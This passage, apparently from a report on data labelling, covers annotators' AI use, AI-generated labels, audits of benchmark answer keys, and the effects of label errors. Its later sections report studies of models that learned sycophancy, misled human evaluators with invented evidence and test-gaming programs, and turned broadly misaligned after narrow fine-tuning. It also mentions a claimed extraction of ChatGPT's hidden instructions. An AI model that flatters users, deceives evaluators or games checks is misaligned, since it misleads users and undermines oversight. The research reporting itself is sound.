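They then tried to prevent the practice in an experiment with 720 people. With no restrictions, the estimated share was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked people not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to paste into a chatbot. Disabling copy and paste instead of using an image worked equally well. The researchers found strong evidence, such as impossibly fast work or text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, that 31 people had used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it.

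The AI-written summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, while the human ones kept 31%, but the AI summaries were also much more similar to one another. A customer who just wants a good summary may be better off with the chatbot, but its output is useless for learning how people summarise or which answers they prefer. Training on such text also carries some of the risk of model collapse.

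Some professionals hired to do this work also use AI for it. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had been fired for using AI, and one who had used it shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Reviewers of contractors' work are told in an internal document not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously quick work, and they may not tell suspected contractors what gave them away. Mercor, which had employed two of the three contractors, said its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

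Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and was not one of those dismissed. This person admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others rating too. With two answers to choose from, choosing at random gives the wrong one about half the time, and deliberately picking the worst does so every time. Hidden check questions should expose both practices, but only where one answer is clearly better.

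Neither the experiments nor the interviews give a rate for the industry today. The experiments used one kind of task, chosen because chatbots do it well, and the researchers expected their estimates to become outdated quickly. ChatGPT was of little use in 2023 for tasks such as drawing boxes around pedestrians. The 404 Media interviews show that undisclosed AI use and sabotage happen on commercial projects, but a few anonymous accounts can't establish how often, and dismissals include only the people who got caught. The evidence doesn't justify applying the 33 to 46% from Mechanical Turk to expert labelling in 2026, or assuming that expert labelling is free of AI text.

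### AI labels by design

Developers also use AI labels openly. Anthropic popularised one method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. They gave a language model a question, two possible answers and one principle, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. If the model gave "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20%, those numbers became the label. They then trained a reward model on many such comparisons and on human judgements of helpfulness. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but by writing principles instead of judging each pair.

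In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers trained one model on AI preferences and another on human preferences, then asked people to judge the results. The two models were practically tied on summaries. People preferred the AI-trained model to a baseline fine-tuned only on example summaries 71% of the time, and the human-trained model to the same baseline 73% of the time. On questions that could provoke harmful replies, 88% of the AI-trained model's answers were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-trained model's.

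AI can also be more accurate than crowd workers at ordinary classification. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a text was about content moderation, and whether it treated moderation as a problem or a solution. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the workers' price. The researchers had accepted only crowd workers with good records on the platform.

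This result is impressive, but the researchers used only texts on which two trained research assistants agreed, and counted the assistants' answers as correct. This left out many of the ambiguous texts, where it matters most whose judgement one trusts. ChatGPT also gave the same answer twice 91 to 97% of the time, while two crowd workers agreed 56% of the time. But a model can repeat its mistakes, and different models often make the same ones. On one set of new tweets, only 59% of ChatGPT's relevance labels were correct. It struggled with tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the instructions gave no examples.

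Nobody outside the industry knows what share of labels AI now produces, because developers and suppliers don't publish it. AI labelling has certainly become part of the suppliers' business, however. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, although this presumably includes job interviews and other uses besides labelling. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1, a smaller competitor, generates some of its data, such as descriptions of videos, without human involvement.

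AI labels work best when the instructions spell out what to look for and someone can check a sample of the results. They are much weaker when the judgement depends on experience that nobody has written down. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower.

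## How many labels are wrong, and how are the errors found?

Auditors can't calculate the error rate from the labels alone, and there are usually no other answers to compare them with. Checking every label again would cost about as much as the original labeling, so auditors use software to pick out suspicious labels and ask people to check those. Most audits cover benchmarks, which are small compared with training sets, and in which one wrong label can distort the score of every model tested.

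### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known collections of images, text and sound for label errors. They used confident learning, a method Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang had described in *Confident Learning* (2019).

The method needs only the existing labels and an ordinary classifier. The software sets aside part of the dataset, trains the classifier on the rest, and records the probability the classifier assigns to each category for every example in the part set aside. It repeats this with the other parts until it has covered the whole dataset, so the classifier never scores an example whose label was in its training data.

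The software then works out a threshold for each category. For "jaguar", it takes the n pictures labelled "jaguar" and averages the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the classifier gave to that label:

t(jaguar) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Suppose the threshold is 60% for jaguars and 90% for leopards. If the classifier gives a picture labelled "leopard" a 65% probability of being a jaguar, the picture counts as a probable jaguar. But a picture labelled "jaguar" with a 70% probability of being a leopard doesn't count as a probable leopard, even though leopard is the most probable category. The classifier usually gives leopards a very high probability, so 70% is comparatively low. If a picture reaches several thresholds, it counts as the most probable of those categories.

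The software uses these counts to estimate how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong. If the estimate is 500, it lists the 500 examples where the probability of the given label falls furthest below that of the most likely other label.

Like the Dawid-Skene model, confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true category. It can easily miss a mistake that annotators make consistently, because the classifier learns the mistake from the labels and reproduces it. Some of the errors it finds are really faults in the list of categories. For example, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet were labeled "projectile", which is also correct because a missile is a projectile.

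A flagged label may still be right, so the 2021 team showed flagged examples to five Mechanical Turk workers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten datasets, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. For ImageNet it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 pictures. The workers agreed on a different label for only about half of these. For the rest, they decided that both labels fit or that neither did, or they disagreed with each other.

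These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only what the software had flagged. Experts then reviewed about 1,900 ImageNet pictures, spending over a minute on each, compared with about five seconds for the crowd workers. The experts found a problem with 16% of the labels the software had not flagged, which would bring ImageNet's error rate to about 20%. In more than half of these cases, the given label was correct but another also fit.

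ImageNet's organisers had found only five errors in 1,500 pictures, or 0.3%. They checked whether each picture showed the thing named, while the later experts also counted an error if it showed something else that deserved a label. Much of the gap between 0.3% and 20% comes from these different definitions of an error.

### What later audits found

Later audits examined the tests used for language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-examined part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked samples of fifteen older benchmarks, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) checked the most suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very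 hard questions from many disciplines.

OpenAI audited programming tests twice, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) examined pictures in which annotators had drawn boxes around objects.

| Audit | Sample | Method | Result |
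|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Done with MMLU?* | Part of MMLU's 14,000 questions | People checked each question, using its original source where they could find it | An estimated 6.49% of questions contain an error |
| Vendrow and colleagues, February 2025 | 3,662 questions from 15 benchmarks | People checked every question that at least one model got "wrong" | Faults in 11% of questions in the 14 text benchmarks and 59% in the one with pictures |
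| Truong and colleagues, November 2025 | The 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks | Statistics on models' answers, then human review | Up to 84% of the 50 had faults |
| Zhai and colleagues, February 2026 | All 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam | Experts, with models' answers as extra evidence | 668 verified, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because a model often failed them | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% had serious faults |
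| OpenAI, second audit | 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | Software flagged 286, then AI agents and five engineers per task reviewed those | About 30% broken |
| Penquitt and colleagues, September 2026 | Four picture collections | Crowd workers labelled the objects again, with at least 11 judging each | 5% to 60% more objects than before |

MMLU's 6.49% is an estimate for the whole benchmark, while the 84% and the 59.4% cover only questions the auditors already had reason to suspect. In SWE-bench Verified, 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) were faulty, which is at least 16% of the full 500.

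Many of the errors are in the question itself, so correcting the answer wouldn't fix them. In the fourteen text benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, and corrected the answers to only 26. One arithmetic problem gives the number of cow stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. In a reading test, a worker made a question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", so that it asks what the gender income inequality in Bahrain isn't.

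The marking software can also reject a correct answer. Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 they reviewed in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. More than nine in ten of the invalid questions were due to marking faults. In one, the software accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

Programming benchmarks are especially prone to such errors because automatic tests take the place of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must repair a fault in a real program without seeing the tests. In one task, the tests require a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Three experts had vetted every task before the benchmark was released, but such cases remained.

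If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and OpenAI found that their training data had included some of the solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after its second audit. By then, models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. About 30% of its tasks were broken, so models with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, for instance because some tests were too lenient.

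In object detection, the most common error is a missing box. Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and by 40% in COCO, which shows everyday scenes. KITTI's makers had left out some of these objects deliberately by not labelling certain regions. Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, the missing boxes came to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 7.3% in COCO.

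Software is poor at finding such gaps. In an earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people thoroughly relabel the pedestrians in KITTI's pictures, then tested how many of the errors automatic methods could find. Even the best methods missed up to 66% of them.

The figures for Humanity's Last Exam are easy to misread. That Zhai and colleagues verified only 668 questions doesn't mean the other 1,832 had wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the explanation that comes with an answer, which doesn't affect the score. Correcting the benchmark raised models' accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions where the wording or the answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on changed questions gives the share that changed.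 For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, this is

9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 26%

and four of the other six models listed give the same result. So about a quarter of the text-only questions used in this comparison probably had a fault that could affect scores. The auditors work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that were among those tested, but the correction helped Qwen about as much as its rivals.

### Do corrections change the rankings?

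Label errors usually change models' scores more than their ranking. Correcting ImageNet left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, and the models listed in *HLE-Verified* also kept their order. Penquitt and colleagues found largely stable rankings in object detection. This makes sense if a faulty question lowers every good model's score by about the same amount.

Models can rank very differently when they are scored only on mislabelled examples. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the ImageNet pictures for which workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the old labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models learn annotators' habits, including their habitual mistakes.

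The choice of pictures probably explains some of this reversal. A picture qualified only if a related network, ResNet-50, had suggested a different label and the workers had accepted it, which gave both ResNets an advantage. The finding still matters for noisier data, because ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if these pictures made up about 9% of the test instead of 2.9%.

A few faulty questions can also change how models rank when the best ones get nearly everything right. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised.

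### Testing whether stronger models disagree more

Confident learning works for datasets with a fixed list of categories. When every question in a test has its own answer, auditors can instead use results from the many models already run on that test. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that do well on other questions should be more likely to get any given question right. Truong and colleagues flagged questions that broke this pattern, using results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark. This helped uncover 16 errors in GSM8K that an earlier revision had missed, as well as a Thai exam question whose right answer had disappeared when text-recognition software misread the Thai numeral seven as a three.

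Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned the same idea into a sharper test. Item response theory is a branch of statistics that examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The two researchers collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. The probability that a model of ability θ gives the answer in the key is

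P = c + (d − c) × S(a × (θ − b))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. S is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which climbs from 0 to 1. A very weak model therefore matches the key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

The researchers first estimated the models' abilities from questions that behaved normally, so that faulty ones wouldn't distort the scale. They then fitted two curves to each question, one with d set to 1 and one with d set to 0:

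sound key: P = c + (1 − c) × S

wrong key: P = c × (1 − S)

The first curve rises with ability and the second falls. On a hard question with a correct key, weak models guess and stronger ones find the answer more often, so the rising curve fits better. If the key is wrong, stronger models more often give a different answer, so the falling curve fits better.

The falling curve fit better for 874 questions, which the researchers ranked by how much better it fit. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the top 200 had a wrong answer key. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no clear best answer. The method needs a varied group of models. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models and 97% with half of them, but 71% with seven.

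These percentages depend on another model's judgement. Some 20,000 questions were too many to check by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged which answer keys were wrong, based on the answers and arguments of several strong models. The 95% therefore partly reflects agreement among strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes it shares with the others. When people reviewed the top of the list, they confirmed many errors but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted an answer key when no answer was clearly best.

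The test can also flag questions whose answer key is correct. If weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the curve falls just as it does when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore recommend that people review the listed questions, and advise against using the list to change answers automatically.

### Errors copied from one benchmark to another

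Expert answers are expensive, so people who build a new benchmark often copy questions, and their mistakes, from an old one. JudgeBench, a test for AI judges, takes the answers to its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Land and Bikel's method flagged 14 of the 97 of these answers it could test. They also found errors from GSM8K in later benchmarks, and report that a copied mistake can appear in many variants of the same question.

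Other errors come from mechanical rules for making labels. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, creates wrong answers by planting mistakes in good ones. Its hardest chat questions pair a short correct answer with a detailed faulty one, and the method flagged 32% of them. A reader may reasonably prefer the more detailed answer despite a small mistake. Elsewhere, a label marks business advice as the better answer even though it claims that women are expected to lead meetings in Japan, apparently because an automatic judge rated a longer answer higher.

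A model that agrees with wrong answer keys unusually often may have seen them before. On the flagged questions about preferences, most reward models agreed with the key about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed 78% of the time. It also scores highly on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks tested.

Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs drawn from public datasets, which may have included some of the test questions. They may also have tuned it, directly or through their choice of data, to do well on these benchmarks. The training data isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right or whether the model has the same tendencies that produced the labels. But the gap of 40 percentage points is good reason to distrust its leaderboard score.

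### When a model knows more than the answer key

Wrong keys matter more as models improve. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key and a the share of questions a model really gets right. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, the share of its apparent mistakes that are the key's fault is

e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

When 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, the key is wrong in 15% of the apparent mistakes made by a model that is right 70% of the time. That share rises to 51% for a model that is right 95% of the time and 84% for one that is right 99% of the time. A perfect model would score 95%, and all of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the key.

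An error in the answer key can penalise a model for being right. According to Zhai and colleagues, the original solution to a physics question in Humanity's Last Exam mixed up several kinds of energy and arrived at a negative value where only a positive one makes physical sense. In a 50-question test, each such error would take two percentage points off the score of a model that answers correctly.

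Crowd workers can't settle a dispute like this, and a second physicist might make the same mistake as the first. Someone has to go through both calculations and find the step where they differ. This takes more work than comparing final answers, but it gives a reason to prefer one answer without relying on who produced it.

Checking only the disagreements also introduces a bias. If auditors recheck only the answers marked wrong, they miss cases where the model agrees with a wrong key, so the model's score can rise but never fall. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own audit, which couldn't find a faulty question if every model agreed with its key. Auditors can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the agreements, as the ImageNet experts did with labels the software had passed.

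### Can models correct the answer keys?

Models make audits much cheaper, which makes it tempting to let them make the final decisions too. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, used three AI judges to examine 15 sets of Arabic test questions and removed the 5.3% of questions that all three judged flawed. One answer key gave NATO 15 members, although it has 32. OpenAI's second audit suggests that AI reviewers don't necessarily flag too many errors, since its agents marked 200 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as broken and the engineers marked 249.

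But models often make the same mistakes, and Kohli's judges were sometimes wrong even when all nine agreed. In an example from Vendrow and colleagues in early 2025, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. "It" refers to the coffee, but most of the models they tested chose the pen. A majority vote among those models would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and every model that made the mistake would then have been marked correct.

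Removing disputed questions is safer than rewriting them because it doesn't add new errors to the answer key. But it can also delete questions that reveal a weakness all the models share. Scores would go up and the benchmark would look cleaner, but the models would still have the weakness. The Jais team published the questions it removed, so others can look for such cases. Zhai and colleagues likewise kept their 689 uncertain questions as a separate set, with notes on what kind of expert could resolve them.

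Human experts can also overcorrect. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asks what share of the drafted tokens should pass if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of them, because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revisers changed it to exactly all of them, as the theory predicts. An engineer who has run the test on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer.

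Other methods use models only to choose which questions people should check. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of unrelated cities. The answer in the key should then be obvious, so if models still fail to choose it, a person examines the question. The researchers don't treat this failure as proof of an error, because the substitution may only have made the question odd.

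Automatic correction is still unreliable. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found that repairing the benchmark automatically was difficult even when models were told what type of error people had found in a question. Newer models would probably do better, but someone would still have to check their repairs against evidence from outside the models, such as the original source, a working program or a proof.

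## What do labelling errors do to the models trained on them?

Wrong labels in training data can change how a model behaves, while those in a benchmark distort its score. The damage depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern than on how many there are. Random errors, such as stray clicks, can produce any wrong label, while systematic errors repeat the same one, as when annotators regularly mistake one breed of cat for another.

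### Random errors mostly cost data

Suppose a picture collection has ten categories, and a software fault replaces 80% of the labels with a wrong one chosen at random. Then 20% of the cat pictures still have the label "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 8.9% of them. Training pushes a network's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, so for a cat picture the network learns to give "cat" about 20% and every other label about 8.9%. A classifier outputs the most probable label, which is still the right one.

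If a share η of the labels is wrong and there are K categories, the right label stays ahead as long as

1 − η > η / (K − 1)

This holds when η is below (K − 1) / K, or 90% for ten categories. Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows indefinitely. But real training sets are finite, and a network with enough weights can memorise individual wrong labels.

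In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested this tolerance by adding randomly labelled copies of pictures to a correctly labelled collection. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network still recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits. Some random labels are right by chance, so the right digit had 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit had 9.9%. On a harder collection with ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

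A network needs a much larger dataset to learn well despite random labels. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The totals were about 22,000 and 510,000 labels. The researchers also found that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining random ones. A customer with a fixed budget suffers both, because each careless answer takes the place of a correct one.

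This tolerance also depends on the model giving only its most probable label. A language model often picks its answer at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it can repeat a wrong answer from its training data even if that answer was not the most common one.

### Consistent mistakes become the lesson

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. A classifier therefore fails when a wrong label is the most common one among similar examples, which can happen even in a dataset with few errors overall.

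Suppose 2% of the pictures in a cat collection show Burmese cats, and annotators label 60% of those "Siamese". Only 1.2% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than the 80% in the earlier example, but the network learns that a typical Burmese cat is probably a Siamese. Buying more labels from the same annotators only makes the network more certain of this. If those annotators also label the test pictures, the network will score well because the test labels contain the same error.

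Preference data work in a similar way. Suppose a share p of careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B, but a random share e of the choices gets flipped by misreadings and wrong clicks. The share of recorded choices that favour A is then

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = p × (1 − 2e) + e

If 90% of judges prefer answer A to answer B and a quarter of the choices are flipped, only 70% of the records favour A. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 to ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. A still gets the higher score, as it does whenever fewer than half of the choices are flipped. But when opinion is nearly even, finding out which answer people prefer takes about four times as many comparisons. If the developer adds this score to others, the smaller gap also makes a strong preference count for less than it should.

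Labels are probably flipped more often on some questions than on others. If a confident wrong answer misleads people so often that 60% of their choices are flipped, a 90% preference for the correct answer becomes 42% in the data. The reward model then gives the wrong answer the higher score.

### What raters reward

Early preference data were noisy. Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, published in 2022, records which of two answers crowd workers found more helpful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that a reward model with 52 billion weights predicted about 72% of the choices it hadn't seen. At most about 28% of the choices were therefore unpredictable, and some of those would reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes.

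The same researchers suspected that raters reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user's views consistently had one of the strongest effects. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The bias towards agreement is small in any single comparison, but training against a reward model can enlarge it by repeatedly favouring whatever scores highest.

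For a tougher test, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that corrected or endorsed them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on hard subjects, so hiring more non-experts won't fix the problem there. The researchers had selected the most persuasive endorsements from thousands of attempts, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary answers mislead people.

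Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long. They tested whether training a model for approval makes people more likely to approve flawed answers. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. Another small model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

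For the reading task, the team used one reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the team imitated the students' habits by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong reading answers, up from 46.7%.

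For example, the trained models invented supporting evidence, or wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests students tended to try, without being asked to do either. The experiment used models with 7 billion weights and set short time limits for checking their answers, and careful experts would probably catch more of the errors. But many commercial annotators also work under time pressure, and students' verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of only 0.63, although each program was simply right or wrong.

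### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

OpenAI had a similar problem with a commercial model. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

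According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift larger because they can favour agreeable answers.

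Before the update's release, automatic tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results look good. Like the thumbs-up data, the trial largely measured whether people liked the answers, so it couldn't have settled whether the model was sycophantic.

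OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the other changes. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the rollback and found differences that could also explain the flattery. The episode is good evidence that user approval can hide a fault from a developer, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the flattery.

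### How much of the blame belongs to raters?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that raters matter less than earlier work indicated. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

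In a worrying exception to the averages, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The voters ask their own questions and choose whichever answer they like, while the annotators took part in a project about differing values, so the instructions may explain the difference as much as the people do.

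Replacing raters with AI judges doesn't remove the bias. The same team looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that led an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. It then compared training a small model with rubrics that stressed these values and with rubrics that played them down. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, a modest effect given that the team had deliberately chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy.

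In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined when sycophancy appears during training. After each stage, they tested whether three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights (Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or flattered people who asked for advice. The models' sycophancy scores before any preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

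Much of the sycophancy came from pretraining and from fine-tuning on example answers. Those answers are also labels, written by people or models, so user ratings are not the only labels to blame. Ratings may still be partly to blame for the GPT-4o update, because a commercial developer can use far more of them and give them more weight than these open projects did.

### When narrow errors affect everything else

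In the examples so far, models learned the errors in their labels or learned to please people. Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

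Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. In the original tests, fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't either when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The faulty code alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and it seems to matter whether an answer looks like an attempt to harm the user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, money, car repair and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, which they defined as showing malicious intent towards people or promoting illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors, which are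 harder for reviewers to spot, did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

The team's explanation is that pretraining text contains many kinds of character, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the model's internal patterns for such characters, so the model also picks up their other habits. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these patterns in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening the pattern in the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

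Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a test question usually drew more harmful answers the closer it was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. If they are right, labelling errors should do most of their harm on questions similar to the mislabelled examples, instead of giving the model a new character.

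### How much bad data does it take?

Several teams have mixed bad examples with good ones. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured whether small models under pressure contradict what they otherwise say is true. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained misaligned models for a different purpose, using data that was half ordinary chat. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers in four subjects.

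| Study | Bad data | Mixed with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Misalignment at 25% bad data |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | Mild misalignment at 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers on finance, health and law | Correct answers | Noticeable only above 75% |
| *Activation Oracles* | Three kinds of risky or wrong advice | Ordinary chat | At 50%, one of six models clearly misaligned |
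| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical advice | General instructions | At 1%, honesty score down 25% in one model and 8% in another |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Harmless chat | GPT-4o below 0.4% misaligned answers, even at 90% |

The 1% result is the most alarming, but it is fragile, because on a second test, of deception, one of the two models did better with 5% bad data than with none. The results from Ouyang and colleagues also call for caution, because their paper elsewhere describes much greater harm from small shares of bad data. The most reliable conclusion is that the threshold depends on the subject, the model and the test.

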